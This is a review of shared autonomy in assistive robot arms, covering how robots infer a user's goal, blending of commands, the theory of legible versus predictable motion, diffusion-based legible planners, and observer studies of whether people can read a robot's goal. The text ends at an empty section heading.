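# Can users tell which goal an assistant has inferred? Legible motion and displayed intent

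## How an assistant infers a goal and why the user may not see it

In shared autonomy, a system infers what its user wants and combines its own actions with the user's commands. Assistive robot arms are the standard example. Suppose an operator uses a joystick to steer an arm towards a spoon that lies beside a fork. The joystick moves along two axes and the arm has seven joints, so lining up the fingers with a thin handle is slow. The robot could do that part well if it had identified the right utensil, but it has to infer this from the joystick movements alone. If it infers that the goal is the fork, the operator can correct it only after noticing the mistake.

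*Shared Control/Autonomy*, a survey by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026), traces the idea of inferring a user's goal to the early 1970s, when engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory built systems that observed an operator's inputs, inferred the desired task and acted on it. The term "shared autonomy" appeared about twenty years later, and many researchers use it interchangeably with the older "shared control". Most work since then has tried to improve the inference. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, by Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), points out that even in successful systems, the robot continuously interprets the operator's input while the operator has little access to what the robot has inferred.

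### From joystick pushes to a belief

Goal inference starts from a list of candidate goals. Mullen, Mosier and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback*, assume that the robot has this list before the task begins. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, take theirs from camera images of the scene. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) treats drawing up the list as a separate challenge. The list matters because a goal missing from it, such as a napkin, has probability zero however much the user pushes towards it.

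The robot assigns each candidate a probability, and these probabilities together make up its belief. Every push on the joystick changes the belief by Bayes' rule:

new belief in a goal ∝ (probability of this push if the user wants that goal) × (old belief in that goal)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; the robot then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. To calculate the probability of a push, the robot needs a model of the user. Mullen and colleagues use a "noisily rational" model, as do Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues in *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (2024). In this model, a push becomes exponentially more likely the better it serves the goal, and a constant, β, sets how sharply the probability rises. At β = 0 the model treats the user's pushes as random, and as β grows it treats them as closer to perfect.

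Suppose an assistant starts with a belief of 0.5 in each of two goals, a fork and a spoon. The operator pushes to the right. Under the model, that push is three times as likely if the operator wants the fork as if they want the spoon, so the odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, a belief of 0.75 in the fork. A second such push raises the odds to 9:1, or 0.90. If the designer had chosen half the value of β, each push would favour the fork by only about 1.7 to 1 (in the approximation that Mullen and colleagues use), and the same two pushes would end at 0.75 instead of 0.90.

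Now suppose the operator wants the spoon, and pushed right twice to get around a glass in front of it. The update was correct given the model, but the model did not include the glass. People steer in different ways, as Dragan and Srinivasa observed in *Assistive Teleoperation* (2012). Some take a direct path and others make progress in one dimension at a time, and some go over an obstacle where others go around it, so a predictor that fits one way of steering will misread another.

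### Blending and the stalled arm

Once the robot has a belief, it computes a command of its own, and the system blends this with the operator's:

u = (1 − a) × user command + a × robot command

Here u is the command the arm executes, and a is a number between 0 and 1. At a = 0 the operator gets no help, and at a = 1 the robot acts alone. In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) proposed that a should depend on the robot's confidence in its prediction. In *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, Trautman (2015) described linear blending as a de facto standard.

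Designers set the value of a in different ways. Mullen and colleagues fix it at 0.4, so the operator's command always carries more weight. Belsare and colleagues let it rise with confidence in the most likely goal. In *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* (2012), Dragan and Srinivasa compute confidence from distance alone. It is 1 at the predicted object and falls to 0 at a set distance from it. Under that rule, an operator who passes close to a wrongly predicted fork on the way to something else raises the robot's confidence that the fork is the goal.

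Back at the table, the arm has cleared the glass and hangs between the two handles. The operator pushes left towards the spoon at full speed, which we can write as −1. A robot that heads for its most likely goal commands full speed to the right, +1. With a = 0.5 the sum is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (+1) = 0, and the arm stalls. (At a = 0.4 it would creep left at a fifth of full speed, and at a = 0.6 it would creep right.)

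*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) describes the same deadlock between a person and a robot who push a table in opposite directions with equal force. According to the paper, the deadlock does not occur in shared autonomy, because in its formulation the operator's actions do not directly change the state of the task. Under blending, the operator's command does move the arm, so the deadlock returns.

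The outcome depends on how the operator interprets the stall. Continuing to push left will make the robot switch to the spoon: if each push favours the spoon by 3 to 1, the robot's belief in the fork falls to 0.75, then 0.50, then 0.25. But the operator has no particular reason to expect this. The arm may have stopped short of an obstacle, or a motor may have failed. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, note that a robot's hesitation can reflect caution, yielding, replanning or failure. The operator should steer around an obstacle and stop for a fault, but keep pushing left if the robot has guessed the wrong goal.

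Suppose the operator lets go of the joystick to see what the arm does, so the user command is now 0. If the robot updates only on pushes, its belief stays at 0.90, and the arm sets off towards the fork at half speed. Hoegerman and colleagues' controller goes further, raising a in steps while the joystick is idle. This makes sense if the operator can see the inferred goal, because letting go then amounts to agreement. An operator who cannot see it may have let go out of confusion.

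A user who changes their mind can get stuck in the same way, even if the robot correctly inferred the original goal from their early pushes. Jeon, Losey and Sadigh (2020), in *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions*, use the term "over-assistance" for a robot that holds its user at a likely but incorrect goal. In their own design, the joystick's function changes during the task. At first its movements select the goal, but once the robot is confident, they only adjust how it gets there. A user who switches late from one coffee cup to another may then have no input left that leads to the new cup, so the designers add a term in training to keep such inputs available.

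### Why watching the arm may not settle it

Belsare and colleagues write that many systems simply assume the robot's visible behaviour will make its inference clear. The positions of the spoon and fork are enough to make this doubtful. Hoegerman and colleagues use the same two objects to illustrate that an operator cannot reliably tell which of two goals the robot is moving towards when the goals are close together.

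Blending makes the motion harder to interpret because part of it comes from the operator's own command. To recover the robot's share, the operator would have to subtract (1 − a) times their own input from the motion and divide the rest by a. They would have to do this in real time without being shown a, which may be changing. When the arm stalls, as in our example, there is no motion to interpret.

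Some robots also head for neither object while they are unsure. In the controller of Hoegerman and colleagues, the robot's command points towards the average of the goals, weighted by belief. If the handles lie 10 cm apart and the robot's belief that the user wants the fork is 0.75, the arm aims at a spot 2.5 cm short of the fork. Another robot with the same belief might head straight for the fork.

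An observer watching a robot act alone does not have to separate two commands in this way, so evidence that observers can read a motion does not automatically apply to operators.

### What the user might want to know

A label reading "fork" would clear up the stall at once, but an operator may also want to know what path the arm will take. Dragan and Srinivasa point out in *Assistive Teleoperation* that the usual randomised planners produce a different path each time they run on the same task, so an operator who knows the goal can still see the arm move somewhere unexpected.

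A label that reads "fork" doesn't show which alternatives the robot is still considering or how likely it rates them. Those probabilities affect how much correcting the user still has to do. If the robot's belief in the fork is 0.55, one leftward push of the kind described above puts the spoon ahead, but at 0.99 it takes five.

Mullen and colleagues distinguish between showing *intent* and showing *inference*. A robot shows its intent by revealing the goal it currently means to reach and how it means to get there. To show its inference, it must also reveal the other possible goals and its confidence, and perhaps prompt the user when it needs more guidance. Belsare and colleagues call a display sparse if it shows only the most likely goal and rich if it adds information from the rest of the belief. A rich display takes more reading, which the operator has to do while steering.

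### Two remedies

Legible motion shows the goal through the movement itself. A robot arm reaching for a fork might swing wide to the fork's side early on, so that its path is unlikely to end at a nearby spoon. This path is less *predictable*, meaning that someone who already knew the goal would have expected a straighter one. Legibility is how quickly and confidently a person can work out the goal from the motion, and the theory of legible motion expresses this as a formula that a robot can optimise.

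A displayed goal is an explicit signal, such as a box drawn around the fork on a screen, a spoken word, a vibration at the wrist, or a line of text. Belsare and colleagues extend "legibility" to displays, which is useful because it lets us compare how well a movement and a screen convey the same goal.

Pagliarani and colleagues argue that a robot should show the goal it has inferred mainly through motion, with other signals reserved for whatever ambiguity remains, but Hoegerman and colleagues think that everyday settings often require an explicit signal. Dragan and Srinivasa had suggested both by 2012, after one of their users told them that the robot's help was welcome as long as the user could see it was correct. Either method can improve the robot's guess only through what the user does after seeing it.

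### What counts as an improvement

Studies of these remedies measure different things, often under similar names. The following terms keep them apart.

| Outcome | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Conflict | The user's and the robot's commands pull towards different goals |
| Correction | Input that moves the system off a wrong goal, and the time this takes |
| Effort | How much input the user gives, or how demanding the user finds the task |
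| Acceptance of assistance | The share of a task during which the operator gives no input and lets the system act |
| Reported trust | What the user answers when a questionnaire asks about trust |
| Calibrated trust | Trust that rises when the system is right and falls when it is wrong |

Improving one of these measures need not improve another. When our operator let go of the joystick, effort fell, acceptance rose and the commands no longer conflicted, but the arm moved to the wrong piece of cutlery. Accepting what a system does when it is wrong is overreliance, yet it would look like a success in a study that measured only effort. An operator who sees "fork" on a screen and pushes hard to the left may briefly exert more effort but still finish sooner.

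Belsare and colleagues use the number of times the robot's predicted goal switches during a trial as a proxy for corrective inputs. Fewer switches can mean that the robot and user settled quickly on the right goal, or that the user never noticed a wrong one. They also record how much of the time the predicted goal matched the intended one, which helps distinguish these cases.

Trust needs the most care because a display might raise users' ratings of the robot equally whether it is right or wrong, which increases reported trust without improving calibration. Pagliarani and colleagues, using terms from earlier work on automation, add two finer requirements. Trust should have *resolution*, meaning that people should trust a robot that grasps successfully nine times in ten more than one that succeeds six times in ten. It should also have *specificity*, meaning that reliable grasping should not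 lead people to expect a safe handover. They prefer behaviour, such as how often people intervene, to questionnaire ratings as evidence of either.

Observer studies ask people to watch a robot and name its goal, and joint-task studies ask them to act on the goal they infer. In studies with operators, experimenters can keep the controller the same and turn a goal display on or off, or vary how much it shows and whether operators see, hear or feel it. Newer work looks at language-model agents that state a plan or their interpretation of a request before acting, so the user can check text instead of watching a robot move. The studies of shared control are mostly small and short. Among the 195 papers from 2020 to 2024 that Hagenow and colleagues reviewed, the studies with more than two participants had a median of 10, and most experiments lasted less than an hour.

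## Theory: how motion can reveal a goal

Early in its movement, a robot arm taking the shortest path to a fork looks much like one reaching for the spoon beside it. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) proposed a mathematical model of what a person can infer from such a movement. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) combined this model with a method for planning movements that are easier to read. The model describes an observer watching a robot act alone. Applying it to an operator who shares control of the arm requires some care, because the operator already knows the goal.

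### Legible and predictable motion

The psychologists Csibra and Gergely distinguish between inferring a goal from an action and inferring an action from a goal. Someone who sees a colleague pour coffee beans into a grinder infers that the colleague wants coffee. Someone who already knows that the colleague wants coffee expects the beans to go into the grinder. Dragan and Srinivasa call motion legible if an observer can quickly and confidently infer the goal from it, and predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect.

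A robot can move as people expect without making its goal clear, although roboticists had tended to assume that the first ensured the second. The assumption holds if there is only one object on the table to reach for. When a fork and a spoon are close together, the expected movement towards either one fits both, so it is predictable but not legible. Dragan and Srinivasa compare this to handwriting. People make an effort to write legibly for others, but we don't expect such careful handwriting in a diary.

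### What the observer expects

The model assumes that the observer expects the robot to be efficient. A cost, C, defines what efficient means, and the observer expects the path with the lowest cost. The predictability of a path is then

predictability = exp(−C)

which lies between 0 and 1 and falls exponentially as the cost rises. C could include anything the observer cares about, such as how close the arm comes to obstacles or how the elbow moves. In the simplest version it is the length of the path.

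Suppose the robot's hand starts at (0, 0), with the fork at (3, 4) and the spoon at (−3, 4), each 5 units away. If the robot is going for the fork, the most predictable path is the straight one. A path that goes one unit to the right and then straight to the fork is 5.47 units long, or 0.47 longer. Since exp(−0.47) is about 0.62, this path is about 62% as predictable as the straight one.

### From part of a path to a goal

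Now suppose the observer doesn't know the goal and has seen only the first part of the movement. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each goal depends on how likely this first part would be if the robot had that goal. To calculate this exactly, we would have to consider every path from the start to the goal, weight each by exp(−C), and find what share of the total begins in the way observed. Dragan and Srinivasa avoid the sum by using only the cheapest path in each case, an approximation that works well when the cost has a simple quadratic form. (Applying it to path length, as we do here, is a simplification.) The result is

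probability of a goal ∝ exp(−extra cost) × prior probability of that goal

where

extra cost = cost so far + cheapest cost from here to the goal − cheapest cost from the start to the goal

The extra cost is how much the robot would have wasted by now if it had been heading for that goal all along. If the goals have equal prior probabilities, the two possible first moves compare as follows.

| First move | Extra length if the goal is the fork | Extra length if the goal is the spoon | Probability of the fork |
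| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One unit straight towards the fork | 0 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| One unit sideways to the right | 0.47 | 1.66 | 0.77 |

The sideways move is an inefficient way to reach the fork, but a much less efficient way to reach the spoon. Only this difference in efficiency matters to an observer guessing which one is the goal, so an inefficient move can be more informative than an efficient one.

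### The legibility score

A movement that makes its goal obvious only at the end is of little use, since by then the hand has arrived. The legibility score therefore averages the probability of the true goal over the whole movement and gives more weight to the early part:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The function f(t) sets the weights. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement, so the weight falls steadily to zero.

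We can follow the probability of the fork along both paths, if the hand moves at a constant speed.

| Distance travelled | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight path | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Sideways first | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

If we give these five readings weights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the straight path scores 0.72 and the sideways path 0.74. The sideways path is ahead only in the first half of the movement, and by the third unit the straight path has a slightly higher reading. That is a small gain for a path 9% longer, though a smooth curve chosen to maximise the score would do better than one abrupt sideways step.

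### How exaggeration emerges

In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa find such a curve by representing the path as a row of points. They begin with the most predictable path and repeatedly shift the points in whichever direction raises the legibility score. For an object on the right, the path bulges to the right before curving back in.

Animators have long exaggerated movements so that audiences can follow them, and some earlier roboticists had programmed animation principles directly into their robots. In her doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan stresses that nobody had to code exaggeration as a strategy here, because it followed from maximising the score. She applies the same mathematics to pointing gestures and deliberately deceptive movement.

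How much the optimiser exaggerates depends on the scene. Moving the two objects closer together makes the straight path more ambiguous and the bulge larger. The optimiser also exaggerates more when the objects are near the hand, because a movement that would be a detour of only a few centimetres on the way to the other object is weak evidence against that object. In our example, doubling every distance, including the length of the first step, would raise the probability of the fork after a straight step from 0.69 to 0.84. Changing f(t) moves the bulge earlier or later.

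An observer expects the arm to stay well clear of obstacles, so Dragan and Srinivasa make the cost depend on distance from obstacles. In one of their examples, however, maximising legibility pushes the path much closer to an obstacle than the observer would expect, because passing on that side distinguishes the goals. The method is also not guaranteed to find the best path, since different starting paths can lead to different results.

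### Why the exaggeration needs a limit

In some scenes the optimiser never stops exaggerating. Dragan and Srinivasa prove this for two goals when the cost is the squared speed of the hand, added up over the movement, instead of path length. With this cost, for a fixed travel time, the cheapest way to reach an object costs an amount proportional to the square of its distance. In our example the squared distance to the spoon minus the squared distance to the fork is 12x, where x is how far right the hand is. Each further unit to the right therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the fork by the same factor, however far out the hand already is. The path still has to end at the fork, but the points along the way can drift outwards without end, and the movement becomes arbitrarily unpredictable. (With path length as the cost the pull fades, because the difference in distance can never exceed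 6 units, the gap between the fork and the spoon.)

The problem comes from the formula for the probability of a goal. The cost so far is the same whichever goal the robot has, so it cancels out when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. An observer who reasoned this way would ignore how wasteful the path had been and keep comparing the fork with the spoon, even if the arm swung out over the edge of the table. A real person would be more likely to conclude that the arm had broken down or was after something else, but neither possibility is on the model's list of goals.

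Dragan and Srinivasa deal with this by setting a maximum cost for the path. They call the set of paths within this limit a "trust region" because they trust the model of the observer there. In our example, a maximum length of 5.3 would allow a sideways step of only about 0.67 units before the hand had to turn towards the fork. Once the path reaches the limit, the optimiser can only make adjustments that raise legibility without raising the cost.

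The theory does not determine where the limit should be. Dragan and Srinivasa look for the point at which further exaggeration makes the movement harder for people to interpret, and their experiments with observers gave some support for having a limit. They acknowledge that the limit only keeps the optimiser away from paths where the model is wrong, and does not correct the model itself.

### A goal in the middle

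Exaggeration works by moving away from the alternatives, which is impossible if there are alternatives on both sides. Suppose we add a knife at (0, 4), between the spoon and the fork, and the robot is going for the knife. All three start at a probability of 0.33. Moving one unit straight ahead raises the knife's probability to 0.39. Moving one unit to the right instead lowers it to 0.29 and raises the fork's to 0.55, so the observer would wrongly guess the fork.

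Dragan and Srinivasa find that for a goal that lies between others, the most legible path is the predictable, straight one, so the observer has to wait to see which object the robot is reaching for. A crowded table will have many such objects. This is a good reason to consider displays as well, since a box on a screen can mark a middle object as easily as any other.

### Plans as well as paths

A robot can also reveal its goal through the order of its actions. If it is laying the table for either soup or salad, both meals need napkins but only the soup needs a ladle. Fetching the ladle first shows early on that the meal is soup, and this adds no work if the order doesn't otherwise matter.

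Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, extend the model from paths to plans of this kind. For each goal, they divide the cost of the best plan by the cost of the best plan that includes the actions seen so far. A ratio of 1 means the robot's actions so far fit a best plan for that goal, and lower ratios make the goal less probable. In tests on standard planning problems, more legible plans were generally less efficient, and the achievable legibility varied with the type of problem. They also needed an extra term to balance legibility against efficiency, much as Dragan and Srinivasa had needed a cost limit.

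Persiani and Hellström also point out that a plan has to be legible according to the observer's idea of the robot, which may be mistaken. The robot therefore needs a model of what the observer believes about it. In our table example, if the arm swings right to signal that it is reaching for the fork, a person who sees a glass in front of the arm may think it is only avoiding the glass. A planner that left the glass out of the observer's expected cost would still score this movement as highly legible.

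### From showing a goal to showing a guess

In assistance, the robot has to infer the user's goal, whereas so far the observer has had to infer the robot's. Dragan and Srinivasa had derived their approximation for goal probabilities for this case in their 2012 research on assistive teleoperation, a year before the work on legibility. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the change as a move from legible intent to legible belief, in which the robot has to show what it thinks the user wants and how sure it is.

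An assistant that infers a user's goal can infer the wrong one, a possibility the original model does not consider. A robot that chose its own goal cannot be wrong about it, so the only drawback of exaggerating its motion is a longer path. An assistant that exaggerates its motion may also be heading toward the wrong object.

Suppose the user wants the spoon and the robot has inferred the fork. Moving one unit straight towards the fork leaves the hand 4.82 units from the spoon, while moving one unit sideways leaves it 5.66 units away. The sideways movement shows the mistake more clearly, but the hand then has farther to travel to correct it. This and the next two paragraphs are inferences from the model, not experimental results.

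The user might make up for this by noticing the mistake sooner. Suppose they step in once the probability that the robot is going for the fork reaches 0.77. This happens after 1 unit on the sideways path and after about 1.4 on the straight path. The hand on the straight path is then 4.8 units from the spoon, so its whole journey is 6.2 units, compared with 6.66 on the sideways path. The same holds for any threshold. At a given level of confidence, the remaining distance to the spoon exceeds the remaining distance to the fork by a fixed amount, so the total journey is shortest when the hand starts out on the shortest route to the fork, which is a straight line. In this model, exaggeration can warn the user of a mistake earlier but never shortens the journey. The earlier warning may still be useful if watching and waiting are tiring, or if the arm is heading for something fragile.

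The prior probabilities also need to change. An observer with no other information can treat the fork and the spoon as equally likely, but a user who has been pushing towards the spoon probably expects the robot to have understood. If they think it guesses correctly nine times in ten, they start with a probability of only 0.1 that it is heading for the fork. A straight step raises this to 0.20 and a sideways step to 0.27. On either path, the hand must travel about 2.3 units before the user thinks a mistake is more likely than not. So the more a user trusts the assistant, the more evidence they need from its motion to recognise a mistake, and a modest exaggeration may not lead them to correct it much sooner.

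### Legible motion in a shared controller

Liu and colleagues had to change the method as well as the purpose. Dragan and Srinivasa optimise a whole path before the robot moves, but an assistant cannot plan that far ahead because the user may push the joystick somewhere else at any moment. Liu and colleagues instead score one action at a time:

legibility of an action = log(probability of the action if the user wanted the inferred goal) − log(its highest probability under any other goal)

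The probabilities come from the same noisily rational model of the user that the robot uses to interpret joystick pushes. In effect, the robot makes the push that a user who wanted the fork would be much more likely to make than a user who wanted the spoon. At each step it chooses the action with the highest value of

λ × legibility − remaining distance to the inferred goal

where λ sets how much legibility matters. At λ = 0 the robot takes the direct route. At the start of our example, a straight step has a legibility of 0.82 and leaves 4 units to go, and a sideways step has a legibility of 1.18 and leaves 4.47 (setting the model's rationality constant to 1). The robot would prefer the sideways step once λ exceeded about 1.3. It considers only directions within a cone around the direct one, which stops any single step from straying too far and so does part of the work of a cost limit.

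The robot's share of the blended command rises from 0.4 towards 0.8 as its confidence in the leading goal climbs above 0.6 and the arm gets closer to that goal. If the user lets go of the joystick, the robot takes over completely. This blending gives the robot the most control near the end of the movement, whereas Dragan and Srinivasa's score gives the most weight to the beginning. Liu and colleagues argue that telling the goals apart matters most near the goal, but a user who wants to catch a mistake early would presumably prefer a clear signal at the start.

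They tested the method with people sharing control. Twenty participants steered a dot across a screen towards one of two targets that lay close together, and the program paused halfway for them to say which target the robot had inferred. With direct assistance, participants answered correctly in 54% of trials, hardly better than chance. They were right in 96% of trials with λ at 5 and in 99% with λ at 10. In a separate study with a real arm, 15 participants gave 27% less input with legible assistance, but the average trial lengthened from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds.

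These large effects suggest that operators can read something from blended motion, but the percentages need some caution because participants knew which target they wanted. Anyone who assumed that the robot had understood would have given the right answer whenever it had. Some participants also found the robot too assertive at the highest setting. Most importantly for correction, Liu and colleagues did not test cases in which the robot was confident and wrong. They warn that legible motion combined with high robot authority could then make the mistaken belief harder for the user to ignore. The user can notice the error more easily but still have to push harder against the arm to correct it.

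### Planners that learn from demonstrations

All the methods above need someone to write down the cost function that observers expect, which is difficult for a complicated arm. Several newer planners instead learn from recorded movements using diffusion models, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from examples. To produce a movement, it starts with a random sequence of actions and removes noise step by step until the sequence resembles the recorded movements.

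Bronars, Cheng and Xu, in *Legibility Diffuser* (2024), showed how to steer this process towards legible movements. At each cleaning step, their program estimates the noise three times: as if the robot were going for the intended object, as if it were going for the other, and with no goal given. The estimate without a goal counts for little or nothing in the settings they used, so the combination is roughly

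(1 + w) × estimate for the intended object − w × estimate for the other object

so that the result moves towards whatever distinguishes the two. The weight w is large at first and then fades, which fits the idea that early legibility matters most. The fading turned out to be necessary for another reason: a large weight throughout could push the arm into positions unlike anything in the demonstrations, from which it often failed to recover.

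This method always aims for the most legible movement it can find. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) instead made legibility adjustable, on a scale from −1 for the most ambiguous movement, through 0 for a predictable one, to 1 for the most legible. They generated many curved paths to each object, ranked them by a legibility score and trained one diffusion model to produce a path for any value on the scale. A second model turns the path into robot actions. A designer could choose a lower value when speed matters more than clarity, or a value near −1 when an opponent is watching.

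In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) use the layout of the scene to choose between legible and efficient motion. Their program draws an ellipse around the route to the intended object. If another object lies inside the ellipse, the program treats the scene as ambiguous and exaggerates the motion. Otherwise it takes the efficient path. To add both styles to an existing diffusion model, they leave the model unchanged and train two small networks to adjust its output, one on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and the other on the most efficient fifth.

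In their simulated reaching task, more legible motion was less efficient when the scene was ambiguous. On scales where 0 and 1 mark the extremes of the training data, the unmodified model scored 0.52 for keeping away from the other object and 0.67 for efficiency. The new method scored 0.70 and 0.43, and their reimplementation of Legibility Diffuser scored 0.89 and 0.13. When the scene was clear, the new method's efficiency rose to 0.80, while Legibility Diffuser still exaggerated its motion and reached only 0.31.

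| Planner | Tested on | Judged by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bronars and colleagues | Simulated and real arms reaching for one of two blocks; simulated kitchen tasks | Computed scores |
| Shi and colleagues | Simulated reaching for one of two blocks, in two and three dimensions | Computed scores |
| Jacquet Crétides and colleagues | A simulated arm and a simulated wheeled robot, each with two possible goals; a demonstration on a real arm | Computed scores |

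All three groups leave studies with people to future work, so their results show only that the planners raise the scores, which are crude substitutes for an observer. All three use a score that adds up the distance, or squared distance, between the hand and the other object, with early moments counting more. This score keeps rising as the hand moves away, even if a person watching would have decided long ago that the robot was broken. Dragan and Srinivasa set a cost limit because of this flaw, whereas here the paths stay sensible mainly because of the demonstrations. Shi and colleagues also use a probability-based score, but it depends only on the hand's position and ignores its speed. Every reaching test had just two objects, so none included the difficult case of a goal in the middle.

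These planners may also be too slow for shared control. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues' system takes about five seconds to generate a movement, with almost all of that time spent in the underlying diffusion model. Liu and colleagues' controller updates 30 times a second. In five seconds, an operator who has noticed a wrong guess could have pushed the arm halfway to the spoon.

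## Experiments with observers: can people read the goal from motion?

Experimenters test whether people can tell where an arm is going by showing them a movement and asking them to name its goal. In some studies, viewers stop a video as soon as they feel sure of the answer. In others, the experimenters stop the movement partway and ask for a guess.

Both designs measure how well people recognise a goal when they only have to watch, often on video, and choose from a few visible objects. A correct answer shows that the motion contained enough information to reveal an assistant's wrong guess, but it doesn't show that a busy operator would notice or correct the mistake.

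Observer studies are easier to run than studies of operators. Liu and colleagues paused their on-screen trials to ask operators what the robot had inferred, but did not ask this in trials with a real arm because stopping it would have interrupted control and posed a safety risk. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) notes that how legible motion affects the feedback people give remains largely unexplored.

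### A direct reach and an exaggerated one

Dragan and Srinivasa tested their theory on people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In their first experiment, 432 recruits watched videos of a character reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. The character was a dot on a screen, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human. For each character, the experimenters prepared one path that scored higher for predictability under their formulas and another that scored higher for legibility. They slowed the videos down, kept HERB's timing and finger movements the same on both paths, and cropped out the human's head so that gaze would not give away the goal.

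Some participants saw a single video and stopped it as soon as they thought they knew the goal. A wrong answer scored 0, and a right answer scored more the earlier it came. Scores averaged 6.75 for the legible paths and 5.73 for the predictable ones, while guessing at random moments would have averaged 2.5. The difference between the paths was statistically significant (p = .019), but the choice of path accounted for only about 2% of the variation in scores (η² = .02). Nearly all the rest was variation among people who had watched the same video.

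The advantage was clearer for the dot and HERB than for the human. People who watched the exaggerated human reach usually answered correctly, but they took longer. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that we have such firm expectations of how humans move that even a slightly unusual movement makes us less sure of the goal.

Other participants judged predictability. They drew the path they expected, watched both videos of one character and rated from 1 to 7 how well each matched. The predictable path scored 0.8 points higher on average, again with an η² of .02. But this did not hold for HERB, whose exaggerated path matched people's expectations at least as well as the direct one. The drawings showed why: some people had expected HERB to reach in a straight line, and others had drawn something close to the exaggerated path. (The paper counts the human reach as supporting the theory, but prints a p-value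 of 0.28 for it, perhaps a misprint for .028.)

Dragan and Srinivasa then asked five people with no technical background what they expected HERB to do, and each described a different motion. One thought the robot's hand was so big that it would have to come in from the right to avoid knocking over the other object. Another also expected it to come from the right, because a robot would be more careful than a human. A third expected HERB to move one joint at a time. Of the remaining two, one thought it would grasp the bottle from above, and the other thought it would push against the other object as a prop.

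The theory needs a cost function that describes what the observer expects, and each of these five people would have needed a different one. Someone who thinks robots swing wide out of caution will also learn less about the goal from an exaggerated path.

### How much exaggeration helps

A second experiment tested whether legible motion needs the cost limit that Dragan and Srinivasa put on their planner. They recruited 320 people and analysed answers from 297. Each person watched a 28-second video of the dot following one of seven paths, and stopped the video when they knew the goal. One path was straight. The planner produced the other six with cost limits that doubled from 10 to 320, and a higher limit allowed the path to swing wider.

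All paths with a limit of 20 or more were significantly easier to read than the straight one. The effect size was .2, ten times that of the first experiment. The average score peaked at a limit of 40 but, contrary to the prediction, did not fall significantly even at 320.

The score gave little information about the middle of the most exaggerated path, because people tended to answer either at the very start or when the hand was about to arrive. In a follow-up, 90 people watched the first half of the straight path, the path with a limit of 40 or the one with a limit of 320. They named the goal, rated their confidence and said how strongly they believed the robot was going for neither object.

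Confidence, with wrong guesses counting against it, was highest at a limit of 40. The paper reports p = 0.45 for the comparison with a limit of 320, but its t of 2.43 corresponds to about p = 0.02. People who saw the most exaggerated path also believed much more strongly that the robot was heading for neither object.

These results support exaggerating the motion, up to a limit, for a dot moving very slowly between two targets. They don't establish a limit for any other robot, because the limit depends on the cost function and the scene.

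### Whether the scores predict what people see

Robot planners still use the legibility score from this work (e.g. Shi et al., 2025). Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, tested how well that score and nine other scoring methods predict people's guesses. Researchers had usually compared the best path their new method could produce with one baseline path. Comparing ten methods in pairs this way would take 45 experiments. Wallkotter and colleagues instead designed a fixed set of paths by hand, measured how often people guessed the goal of each correctly, and checked whether the scoring methods ranked the paths in the same order as people's results did.

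For their main test, they filmed a real arm following eight paths to one of three objects. Each of 640 people recruited online watched one path in four clips, which ended a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the way along, and named the object after each clip. Most of the rank correlations between the computed scores and people's guesses were around 0.5 in size, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The one method that did much better uses people's guesses to calculate its score, so it cannot replace asking people.

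Some correlations were negative, meaning the method tended to rank the clips in the wrong order. These methods deduct points for longer paths. A clip that shows more of the movement covers a longer path but is also easier to read, so the deduction lowered the scores of the clearest clips. Wallkotter and colleagues also didn't tune any of the methods to their scenes, and some might have done better with tuning.

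The researchers' intuitions about legibility were also unreliable. One path modelled on published legible designs became harder to read at the halfway point. The team designed two other paths after discussions with colleagues, and one was particularly easy to read while the other misled viewers at first.

In a further test, 102 people watched videos of a simulated arm following two paths towards one of four cubes. The videos stopped halfway, and each person saw them from one of three angles. The angle affected how often people guessed the right cube, but most of the scoring methods don't account for it. The straight path was more legible by Dragan and Srinivasa's score, but people guessed correctly more often with the other path. This is weak evidence against the score because the test compared only two paths.

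How much of a movement we see depends on the viewing angle. If the fork lies to the right of the spoon, a swing to the right is easy to see when we sit facing the arm, but much less so from the right-hand end of the table, where the hand comes towards us. A planner can allow for this by calculating legibility from the image that the observer sees, as one of the ten methods does. Observers may also miss a signal because they are looking elsewhere. In *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni designed paths for robot waiters that place the legible movements within a particular customer's field of view, and tested them in a 300-person online study.

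### Straight paths can be as clear as curved ones

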